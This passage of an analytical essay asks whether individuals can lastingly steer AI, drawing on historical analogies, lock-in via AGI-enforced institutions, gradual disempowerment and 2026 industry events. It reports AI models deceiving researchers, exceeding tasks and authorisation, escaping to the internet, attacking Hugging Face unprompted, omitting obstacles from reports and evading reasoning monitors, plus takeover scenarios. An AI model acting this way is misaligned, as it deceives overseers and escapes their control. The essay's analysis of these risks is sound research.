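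The gap in weapons may also have been larger than Kokotajlo allowed. At least one military historian considers weapons in the Americas to have been thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia, and small groups of horsemen could scatter thousands of soldiers who had never faced cavalry. The evidence for the conquerors' cunning is also questionable. *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner's article in a student history journal, describes how Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the people they conquered as childlike. Such writers would tend to exaggerate how cleverly the Spaniards had outwitted their opponents.

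Kokotajlo's argument gives too little attention to Cortés's local allies. Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlán. The city of Tlaxcala sheltered Cortés after his retreat and joined his war against the Aztecs, and without such help he would almost certainly have lost. The Spanish later broke the treaties they had made with their allies and ruled the whole region themselves. The Tlaxcalans wanted to free themselves from a powerful neighbour and brought it down, but they could not control the ally they had used. People who build an AI to defeat a rival company or country could make the same mistake.

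Cortés seems to have had leverage. He set out to bring Mexico under Spanish rule and succeeded, and that rule lasted for three centuries. His example shows that individuals in the past could sometimes deliberately change a large part of the world, though it doesn't refute Garfinkel's premise about farming and industry.

How much Cortés mattered depends on what would have happened without him. Kokotajlo answered the charge that he had chosen three lucky adventurers by saying that they came from the same small region at the same time and that dozens of other successful conquerors followed them. This makes luck a less convincing explanation, so it supports his claim that a modest advantage can be enough. But if so many Spaniards and Portuguese were able and eager to do what Cortés did, somebody else would probably have conquered Mexico within a generation.

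## Why gradual AI progress could still allow lasting influence

Some writers think the analogy with earlier revolutions fails even if AI improves over decades, rivals stay close behind one another, and nobody becomes strong enough to dictate terms to everyone else. Such a transition would resemble the spread of farming much more than a sudden takeover would, so Garfinkel's doubts might seem to apply in full. But these writers argue that a slow transition could still end in something permanent, and that people have more choice about AI than they had about the wheel.

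### The risk of extinction

A commenter on Garfinkel's 2018 talk thought the big difference between AI and the agricultural and industrial revolutions was that an AI accident might kill everyone. People can make such an accident less likely by doing safety research or discouraging arms races. The commenter could think of nothing comparable in either revolution, and named only nuclear war and pandemics as risks on the same scale.

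Extinction removes two of the difficulties that the Englishman of 1780 faced. Nobody can reverse it, so a person who prevents it affects every later century. Almost everyone also agrees that it would be bad, so she doesn't have to guess what people in 2250 will value. (Industry did eventually make nuclear weapons possible, but nobody in 1780 could have known that.)

However, although extinction is permanent, avoiding it once doesn't guarantee that humanity will survive later dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone in each decade from now on. If a researcher removed the danger for one decade, humanity would still have only an even chance of surviving the following 135 years or so. If the danger instead lasted just three decades, removing it from one of them would raise humanity's chance of surviving all three from 86% to 90%, and the gain would last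 because the danger would then be over. So the case that individuals can have lasting influence is stronger if the danger is temporary, or if people keep using a safety method once somebody has found it.

Garfinkel also doubted the published case for expecting such an accident. Most of it came from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, which typically described scenarios in which one system suddenly became far more capable and then pursued a badly specified goal. Garfinkel pointed out that machine learning tends to shape a system's goals before it becomes highly capable, because developers give it feedback as its abilities grow. Developers had already trained systems to do things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces. A commenter replied that the stories about badly specified goals were only illustrations, and that an accident is possible whether a system gets its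 goals before or after its abilities.

That reply seems right, but gradual progress does change how much one researcher can add. If weaker systems fail in alarming ways for years beforehand, many other people will start working on the problem too.

### How AGI could preserve an institution

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that several events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes would have extremely persistent effects, and that we can predict whether those effects would be good or bad on average. One of these events is the creation of institutions that AGI enforces. He is responding to people who accept that extinction would be permanent but expect our other effects on the distant future to be unpredictable or to fade.

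Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how such an institution could work. It argues that AGI would allow people to preserve a detailed set of goals, and an institution that pursues them, for millions or perhaps trillions of years. Even if this is possible, that is little evidence that people would build such an institution.

The founders would first need a full record of what they wanted, and written texts leave a lot out. For example, we can't ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma that a new technology has created, and they didn't write down enough for us to work out what they would have thought. An AGI could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length, and people could put new cases to it centuries later. Because it would be software, they could also copy it exactly.

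Stored data can still become corrupted, but comparing several copies can correct the errors. Suppose the founders store a yes-or-no rule in several places. Each copy has a 1% chance of changing in any year, and at the end of each year a machine resets all the copies to whatever most of them contain. The institution loses the rule only if more than half the copies change in the same year.

| Number of copies | Chance of losing the rule each year | Half-life of the rule |
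|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 years |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | about 2,300 years |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 70,000 years |
| 7 | about 1 in 3 million | about 2 million years |

The 1% figure is invented, and ordinary computer hardware is already far more reliable than that. The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies all over the world. Computers can correct errors in a similar way, by doing each part of a calculation several times and using the most common answer. A calculation that would take w steps without error correction then takes roughly w × log(w) steps, which is feasible even for very long calculations.

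It would be harder to keep the institution's AI systems following its goals. Developers do not yet know how to align AGI reliably, and a system's goals might change as it learns on the job, as people's do. Forethought suggests often resetting systems to a version the institution has already tested, and having fresh copies supervise the experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original system, brief each one differently and take a majority vote. If the copies still disagreed, a very cautious institution could refuse to consider the question. It could even stop all philosophy and technological progress, which shows how unpleasant a stable institution might be.

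MacAskill outlines a similar scheme in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. People would give an AGI the power to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AGI in several places, and reload the original to check that its successors still had the same goals. He compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and letting them decide what the American Constitution means.

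The institution would also have to defend itself, but loyal AI systems would not refuse orders as human soldiers can. If the institution had far more AI systems than its opponents, it could watch anyone who might build a dangerous weapon. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the extreme case of one AI watching each person, though much less surveillance would probably be enough. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain probably uses cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched, which the world could not have afforded. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slowest of these rates, the cost would fall to about $2,400 a year after two decades, which a rich world could afford.

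### Reaching lock-in without a conqueror

This institution would have to be stronger than any rival. Forethought argues that even if nobody dominates, most of the world's economic and military powers could agree to create it. Rival states often fail to make such agreements because neither can be sure the other will still keep its promises in thirty years. If they knew how to align AI, they could jointly build systems whose goals reflected a compromise, and arm those systems to enforce it.

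People could gain lasting influence in stages. They could begin with an arrangement that they expected to last a few decades, then use that time to make it last a few centuries. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Lock-in might not need an agreement. If many independent groups sent expeditions into space in different directions, they could eventually be too scattered for anyone to coordinate them again, which would rule out a world government that might once have been possible.

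An agreement is possible, but governments would find it hard to accept. States that hesitate to let foreign inspectors into their weapons plants would have to put an army under the control of machines that their rivals had helped to design.

### Garfinkel's doubts about lock-in

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel said that some things seem to have lasting effects, such as the design of the American Constitution, the outcome of the Second World War and certain software standards. But he found very few cases of long-term lock-in, and fewer still where people could have predicted what would be good. He has also suggested that states have something like a half-life. If half of all states collapsed or changed beyond recognition every 200 years, only 1 in 32 would survive for a thousand years.

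Forethought replies that the causes of past collapses might disappear. A world government, for example, would face no foreign powers. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only 12 years because other countries defeated it. Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

An AGI would not die, whereas human leaders do, and their successors may want something different. MacAskill calls death "a natural brake" on the persistence of values and power. The evidence for this is mixed. Forethought cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways. But the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet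 Union and China.

Another commenter on the talk didn't see how a superhuman AGI would lock in values any more than human brains already do. Under the mechanism above, an AGI could be copied, reset and kept running for a thousand years, which people can't do with a brain. The survival of past states is therefore a poor guide to how long an institution with no rivals, mortal leaders or human soldiers would last, though it is still a good guide for the institutions people have built so far.

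Garfinkel also doubts that anyone could know which parts of a changing world to fix in place, and this doubt is harder to answer. A group of well-meaning Englishmen who built such an institution in 1780 might have enforced their views about women, property and empire for ever. Forethought suggests designing an institution so that it can change only in approved ways, such as through voting or moral reflection. The founders would then need to know much less about what is right, but they would still have to decide who could vote, and perhaps whether AI systems could.

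MacAskill accepts that the case for this work depends on whether anyone can name convincing things to do. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he lists possible actions but warns that at this stage they "aren't deeply vetted". So far, the argument that lasting influence is possible is better developed than the advice on how to use it.

Timing also matters. Garfinkel doubted that people today could do much about a handover to machines that took a thousand years. If some permanent outcome has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, there is a 63% chance that it happens within a thousand years but only a 3% chance that it happens within the next thirty. Forethought argues that society will probably stabilise some of its features eventually. Garfinkel could accept that and still think that people in the distant future will make the decisions that matter. He and MacAskill disagree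 mainly about whether anything irreversible is likely to happen soon.

### Choosing among designs

The commenter who thought AI, unlike the wheel, could take many forms also thought the best form might not become the most widely used. Developers may keep an inferior design because switching is expensive or because customers trust a brand. The commenter expected switching between kinds of AI to be harder than switching between models of steam engine.

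Industrial technology sometimes left room for choice too. George Stephenson built his railways with the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, close to the spacing on the colliery wagonways he knew. Isambard Kingdom Brunel preferred about 7 feet, and his trains performed better in official trials in 1845. But in 1846 Parliament made Stephenson's gauge the standard for new lines, largely because much more track already used it. More than half of the world's railways use it today.

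Stephenson therefore chose a track width that has lasted for nearly two centuries. But it is hard to argue that wider railways would have made the world much better or worse, so choosing a design gives people leverage only if the choice is important. With AI, important choices might include whose instructions a system follows, whether it can refuse them, and whether people can check its reasoning. It is easier to see which of these options would be good than it was for track width. Whether the good options survive depends on how much they disadvantage the companies and countries that choose them.

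### How competition could take the choice away

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how people might lose control without any single AI seizing power. Its first part, about what he calls a "slow-rolling catastrophe", starts from the fact that machine learning is especially good at pursuing measurable goals. A city might, for example, ask an AI to reduce crime and judge it by the number of recorded crimes. The system might prevent burglaries, but it might also discourage victims from reporting them. At first, officials would notice the difference and correct it. As AI took over more of the policing, news reporting and audits, officials would increasingly rely on figures from systems with the same flaw. The statistics could keep improving while people lost the ability to find out what was really happening.

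In the second part, training produces some systems that try to expand their own influence. These systems would be hard to detect, because behaving well would help them get more responsibility. Christiano thinks they could come to dominate the larger system they belong to and then cause sudden breakdowns.

On the account Christiano gave in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, a gradual transition can have a point of no return even if no single AI dominates. Once people had made some collective system much more powerful than themselves, they would have no alternative to it, and it could stop them from undoing what they had done. By then, nearly all the actors in the world would be machines that did not want the changes reversed.

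Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power and each one did what its users asked. They say institutions serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because economies and states need people. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

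If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, competition would weaken those ties one by one. A company that had people check every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and governments would face the competitive pressure Garfinkel described. People would also have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to replace, so society would come to depend on AI sooner. Culture could change in the same direction, because AI companions would offer more patience and affection than most people can get from one another.

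Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state tried to protect people from the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Meanwhile, the companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might become richer for a time while losing any say over what the economy produced. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford what they needed to live.

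Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical parallel from an essay by Beren Millidge. English landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs, so people who own shares in AI companies may not be safe either. The comparison could be too optimistic, because the aristocrats could offer titles, country houses and marriages into old families, which rich manufacturers wanted. It isn't clear what people could offer in an economy of machines.

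*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because chip factories and power grids need functioning states and markets. If AI seriously damaged those institutions, its own progress might stop. People could then have another chance to change course, although they would be starting from a disaster.

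### Does competition leave anyone with influence?

Even if AI could take different forms, competition may push every developer towards the same one. In that case, people today have about as little influence over AI as foragers had over the spread of farming once their neighbours had taken it up.

Imagine two equally rich countries whose economies grow by 3% a year if people make the important decisions and by 6% if AI does. Over 24 years, output doubles at the first rate and quadruples at the second, so if only one country hands over control, the other ends up half as rich. Each government therefore has a strong reason to hand over control whatever the other does, and a president who refuses alone achieves little except to weaken her own country. This is true even if the citizens of both countries would prefer that neither handed over control.

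But the result would be different if the two countries could make an agreement and each could check that the other was keeping it. So the example shows only that acting alone is useless, not that nobody has any influence.

Kulveit and colleagues seem to agree. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but also that it is "currently possible to intervene". They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a more expensive limit gives companies a stronger incentive to get round it. If only some countries adopted the limits, the most powerful economies might become those whose people had the least control. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist they cite, makes a related argument about technology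 in general, that anyone can make an uncompetitive choice for a while, but economic and military competition still constrains what happens on a large scale.

Individuals could still matter if the solution had to be collective, since somebody has to start a movement or draft a treaty, as Clarkson's campaign showed. Governments can also meet, inspect one another's data centres and punish cheating, which early farmers could not do. Garfinkel's worry that an agreement would have to hold indefinitely still applies. Loyal AI enforcers might keep a treaty in force for ever, but giving them that power would be a handover to machines, which the treaty was meant to prevent. If the treaty's terms turned out to be bad, people might be unable to change them.

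### Telling the outcomes apart in time

People can have lasting influence on a slow transition only if it has a point of no return, because otherwise later generations can undo what people do now. More than one outcome must also be possible before that point. Forethought's definition of lock-in includes both conditions, since it requires notable uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future beforehand and much less afterwards. To use this influence well, people must also be able to tell better outcomes from worse ones while there is still a choice.

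Lasting influence may become harder to achieve as the transition goes on. In a talk published as *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. People today understand their institutions fairly well but know little about future AI. People later in the transition will know far more about AI but may understand less and less of what it is doing. The best time to act would then be in between, when the problems are visible and people can still follow them. A thousand-year transition might not reach that stage for centuries, but a thirty-year one might reach it during the careers of people working now.

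Kulveit and colleagues recommend watching for early signs, such as a fall in labour's share of output, a rise in the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and laws that become too complicated for people to understand. Wages would be a dangerous measure to rely on. In a simplified model that they adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as AI starts to take over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. In that model, voters who judged the transition by their pay would be happiest with it shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

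## How much individuals have changed the course of AI so far

People worried about AI have been trying to steer it for more than a decade, so we can check the analogy against AI's own record. If AI is like farming and industry, rivals should soon reproduce any important method, and one company's refusal to go ahead shouldn't matter for long. As with Clarkson, we can ask whether someone made a difference in each case, whether it was the one they intended, and whether it has lasted.

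### How soon rivals matched a new kind of model

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI kept the training method secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. DeepSeek reported that R1 did about as well as o1 on a hard American school mathematics contest, and it published the model and a description of its training. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a similar model on the same day as R1, much as Bell and Gray had both filed papers for a telephone on the same day.

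OpenAI's researchers probably made little difference to whether reasoning models would exist, but their effect on the timing is less clear. DeepSeek was already heading in that direction. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, it had published a way of training models on mathematics by trial and error. But o1 showed that the approach was worth a lot of computing power.

Suppose OpenAI had held o1 back for a time d, and that its nearest rival was working independently and would have finished a time L after o1's actual release. The world would then have got reasoning models later by

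delay = the smaller of d and L

If the rival could only copy OpenAI, it would have had to wait too, and the delay would have been the whole of d.

| OpenAI holds o1 back for | Delay if DeepSeek was working independently | Delay if DeepSeek had to copy o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 1 year | about 4 months | 1 year |
| 3 years | about 4 months | 3 years |

The truth is probably between the last two columns, and closer to the middle column for long delays, because other companies were looking for ways to make models reason. If a single researcher had refused to work on o1, the delay would have been much shorter, since a colleague could have taken over.

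### Companies founded by people who feared AI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. That May, Altman had emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first.

OpenAI did make a difference. Google's researchers had published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but kept it from the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google and many others rushed out products of their own. Somebody else would probably have released a popular chatbot, perhaps a year or more later. OpenAI's founders, who had wanted to keep any one company from getting far ahead, helped to start a race among several.

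Some of OpenAI's staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to build AI more carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, their leader, Dario Amodei (2026), describes his plan for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices because they want the same recruits and customers. When candidates join because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

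Critics think this acceleration outweighs the benefits. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence leads others to race too, which does more harm than good if Anthropic's own safety standards are inadequate. One critic guessed in 2023 that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mainly by causing ChatGPT and GPT-4 to come out earlier. Nobody can check that figure, but we do know that Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it. ChatGPT came out that November, so Anthropic's decision delayed public chatbots of this kind by about half a year at most.

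There is some evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause training more dangerous models if stronger safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published its own framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because the British government was asking companies for such documents and the non-profit now called METR, which evaluates AI models, had been promoting the idea.

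In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was the most demanding part of its policy and had lasted less than two and a half years, though other companies' frameworks survived. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer hold back alone if a competitor was close behind. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this change in a list of complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces that list alongside Amodei's own list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety.

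### Five days without Sam Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, partly so that it could put the organisation's mission ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any employees who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who was one of the four directors. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four, including Sutskever, gave up their seats.

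The directors' decision to fire Altman had a dramatic effect for less than a week. Its lasting effect was probably the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman returned to a friendlier board. They did not claim to be stopping a dangerous project, so we can't tell how the staff would have reacted if they had. But their legal authority gave them little power once the employees, whom OpenAI could not replace, had somewhere else to work.

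The employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. They were able to reverse the board's decision because 700 of them threatened to resign together. A threat from one researcher would hardly have mattered.

### A veto in California

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

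The bill needed only Newsom's signature, so his veto plainly changed what happened next. The result also seems to be roughly what he intended. He asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a related law in December 2025. Supporters of regulation therefore lost about a year and some of the strongest provisions because of the veto.

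We can't tell yet whether these laws will last. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. The question came up again in 2026. According to Calvin, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

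A law can also survive without achieving much. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, separate from its own safety policy. Calvin complains that this framework is weaker and has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

### OpenAI's pause and the model it held back

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed without internet access on 1 October, after a pause of less than a month.

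OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reports that in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond the tasks they set. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done.

Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore got a better model less than two months after they would have got GPT-6.1.

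It is hard to say how much this delay improved safety. According to OpenAI's safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading people who monitored its written reasoning. But GPT-6 Astra is the model already on sale, and GPT-6.2 could still be much safer than the one OpenAI cancelled, in which case the decision had its intended effect.

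### From an employees' letter to a delayed model

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for government support for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They asked for the means to slow down but did not demand a halt. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi's collection of reactions, quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to the car. Another person quoted there liked the goal but did not know how to achieve it or how to measure the speed limit.

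Two months later Amodei used the letter's phrase in the title of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so the employees influenced at least the vocabulary. They may not have influenced the decision, because Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him: AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment.

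OpenAI then made the same commitment, and later that month companies including Anthropic signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six evaluators have company computers and office space and can publish their findings without approval, apart from limited redactions. thezvi thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have already fallen somewhat short of the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

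In a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this.

None of this had obviously slowed AI down by November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the speedup came from the help of AI itself.

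That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed going further. He suggested that developers agree not to exceed certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI better. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. President Trump opposes broad restrictions, although his party had just lost ground in Congress.

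On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

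Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, explains. This goes a very short way towards a proposal from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June. Howard argued that anyone who really wanted to slow AI's self-improvement would stop the leading company from using its best model for frontier research at all, while letting everyone else use it. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite. (Howard himself doesn't want to slow it down.)

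Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing in October, so there probably was a real delay. Meanwhile it kept selling new models, including two released on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have punished the delay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day.

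Even if the delay is genuine, its effect is small compared with that of the speedup. A company that works twice as fast for 46 weeks and stops for the other six still makes about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before. Anthropic still does some work during those six weeks, so the delay probably reduces its progress by less than this example suggests.

### Can a few people redirect AI, or does competition restore its course?

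Heads of AI companies have a kind of influence that no mill owner had in 1780. Very few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, so one executive can delay one of the world's best systems by sending a message to staff. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If he is right, someone deliberately slowed the public release of frontier AI in 2026.

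But every deliberate delay described here lasted months at most, about as long as the leading companies' usual lead over one another. By the earlier formula, a company with independent rivals can't delay the whole field by more than its lead. If Anthropic stopped for three years, its competitors would presumably pass it within the first year. We have not seen a company stop for longer than its lead while its rivals waited.

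People seem to have had more success in changing how companies develop AI. Safety frameworks went from one company's policy to California law in two years, and outside evaluators now work inside a leading company. Garfinkel expected companies to adopt safety measures readily when doing so required little sacrifice, and these measures require fairly little. Anthropic's promise to pause could have required a very large sacrifice, and competition was enough to end it. The evidence of leverage would be much stronger if companies accepted a limit that required a large sacrifice and kept to it, such as the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose on every leading developer before it uses a new model to build the next.

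The founding of OpenAI may still have had the biggest effect in this record. It probably sped AI up more than any pause has slowed it down. A company can start a race by itself but needs its rivals' cooperation to end one. The founders had great power but poor foresight, which is close to what Garfinkel's analogy would lead us to expect.

### Why a few years are too short

We can hardly say anything yet about how long rules will last. If one kind of rule has a half-life of 10 years, about 81% of those rules will survive their first three years. If the half-life is 1,000 years, 99.8% will. So seeing a rule survive for three years barely helps us tell which kind it is.

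An early failure is much more informative than early survival. The short-lived rules would be about 90 times as likely as the long-lived ones to fail within three years (about 19% versus 0.2%). The reversal of Altman's removal and the end of Anthropic's pledge are therefore stronger evidence than the survival so far of SB 53, which is little more than a year old, or of the evaluators' access, which began in October.

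The most important outcomes are also still to come. If Anthropic uses its six weeks to fix a fault that would have let a later system escape, the decision to delay could be one of the most important anyone has made about AI. It might equally change nothing. Even if the delay does prevent a disaster, people may never find out that it did.

Early observers of industrial Britain could easily have underestimated or overestimated how much individuals were changing its course. In April 1791, four years after Clarkson and his friends founded their society, the House of Commons rejected the abolition of the slave trade by 163 votes to 88, and a sensible person might have concluded that the campaign had failed. Twenty years later, a Nottinghamshire knitter whose employer had just raised his pay to keep the Luddites away had good reason to think that machine-breaking worked.
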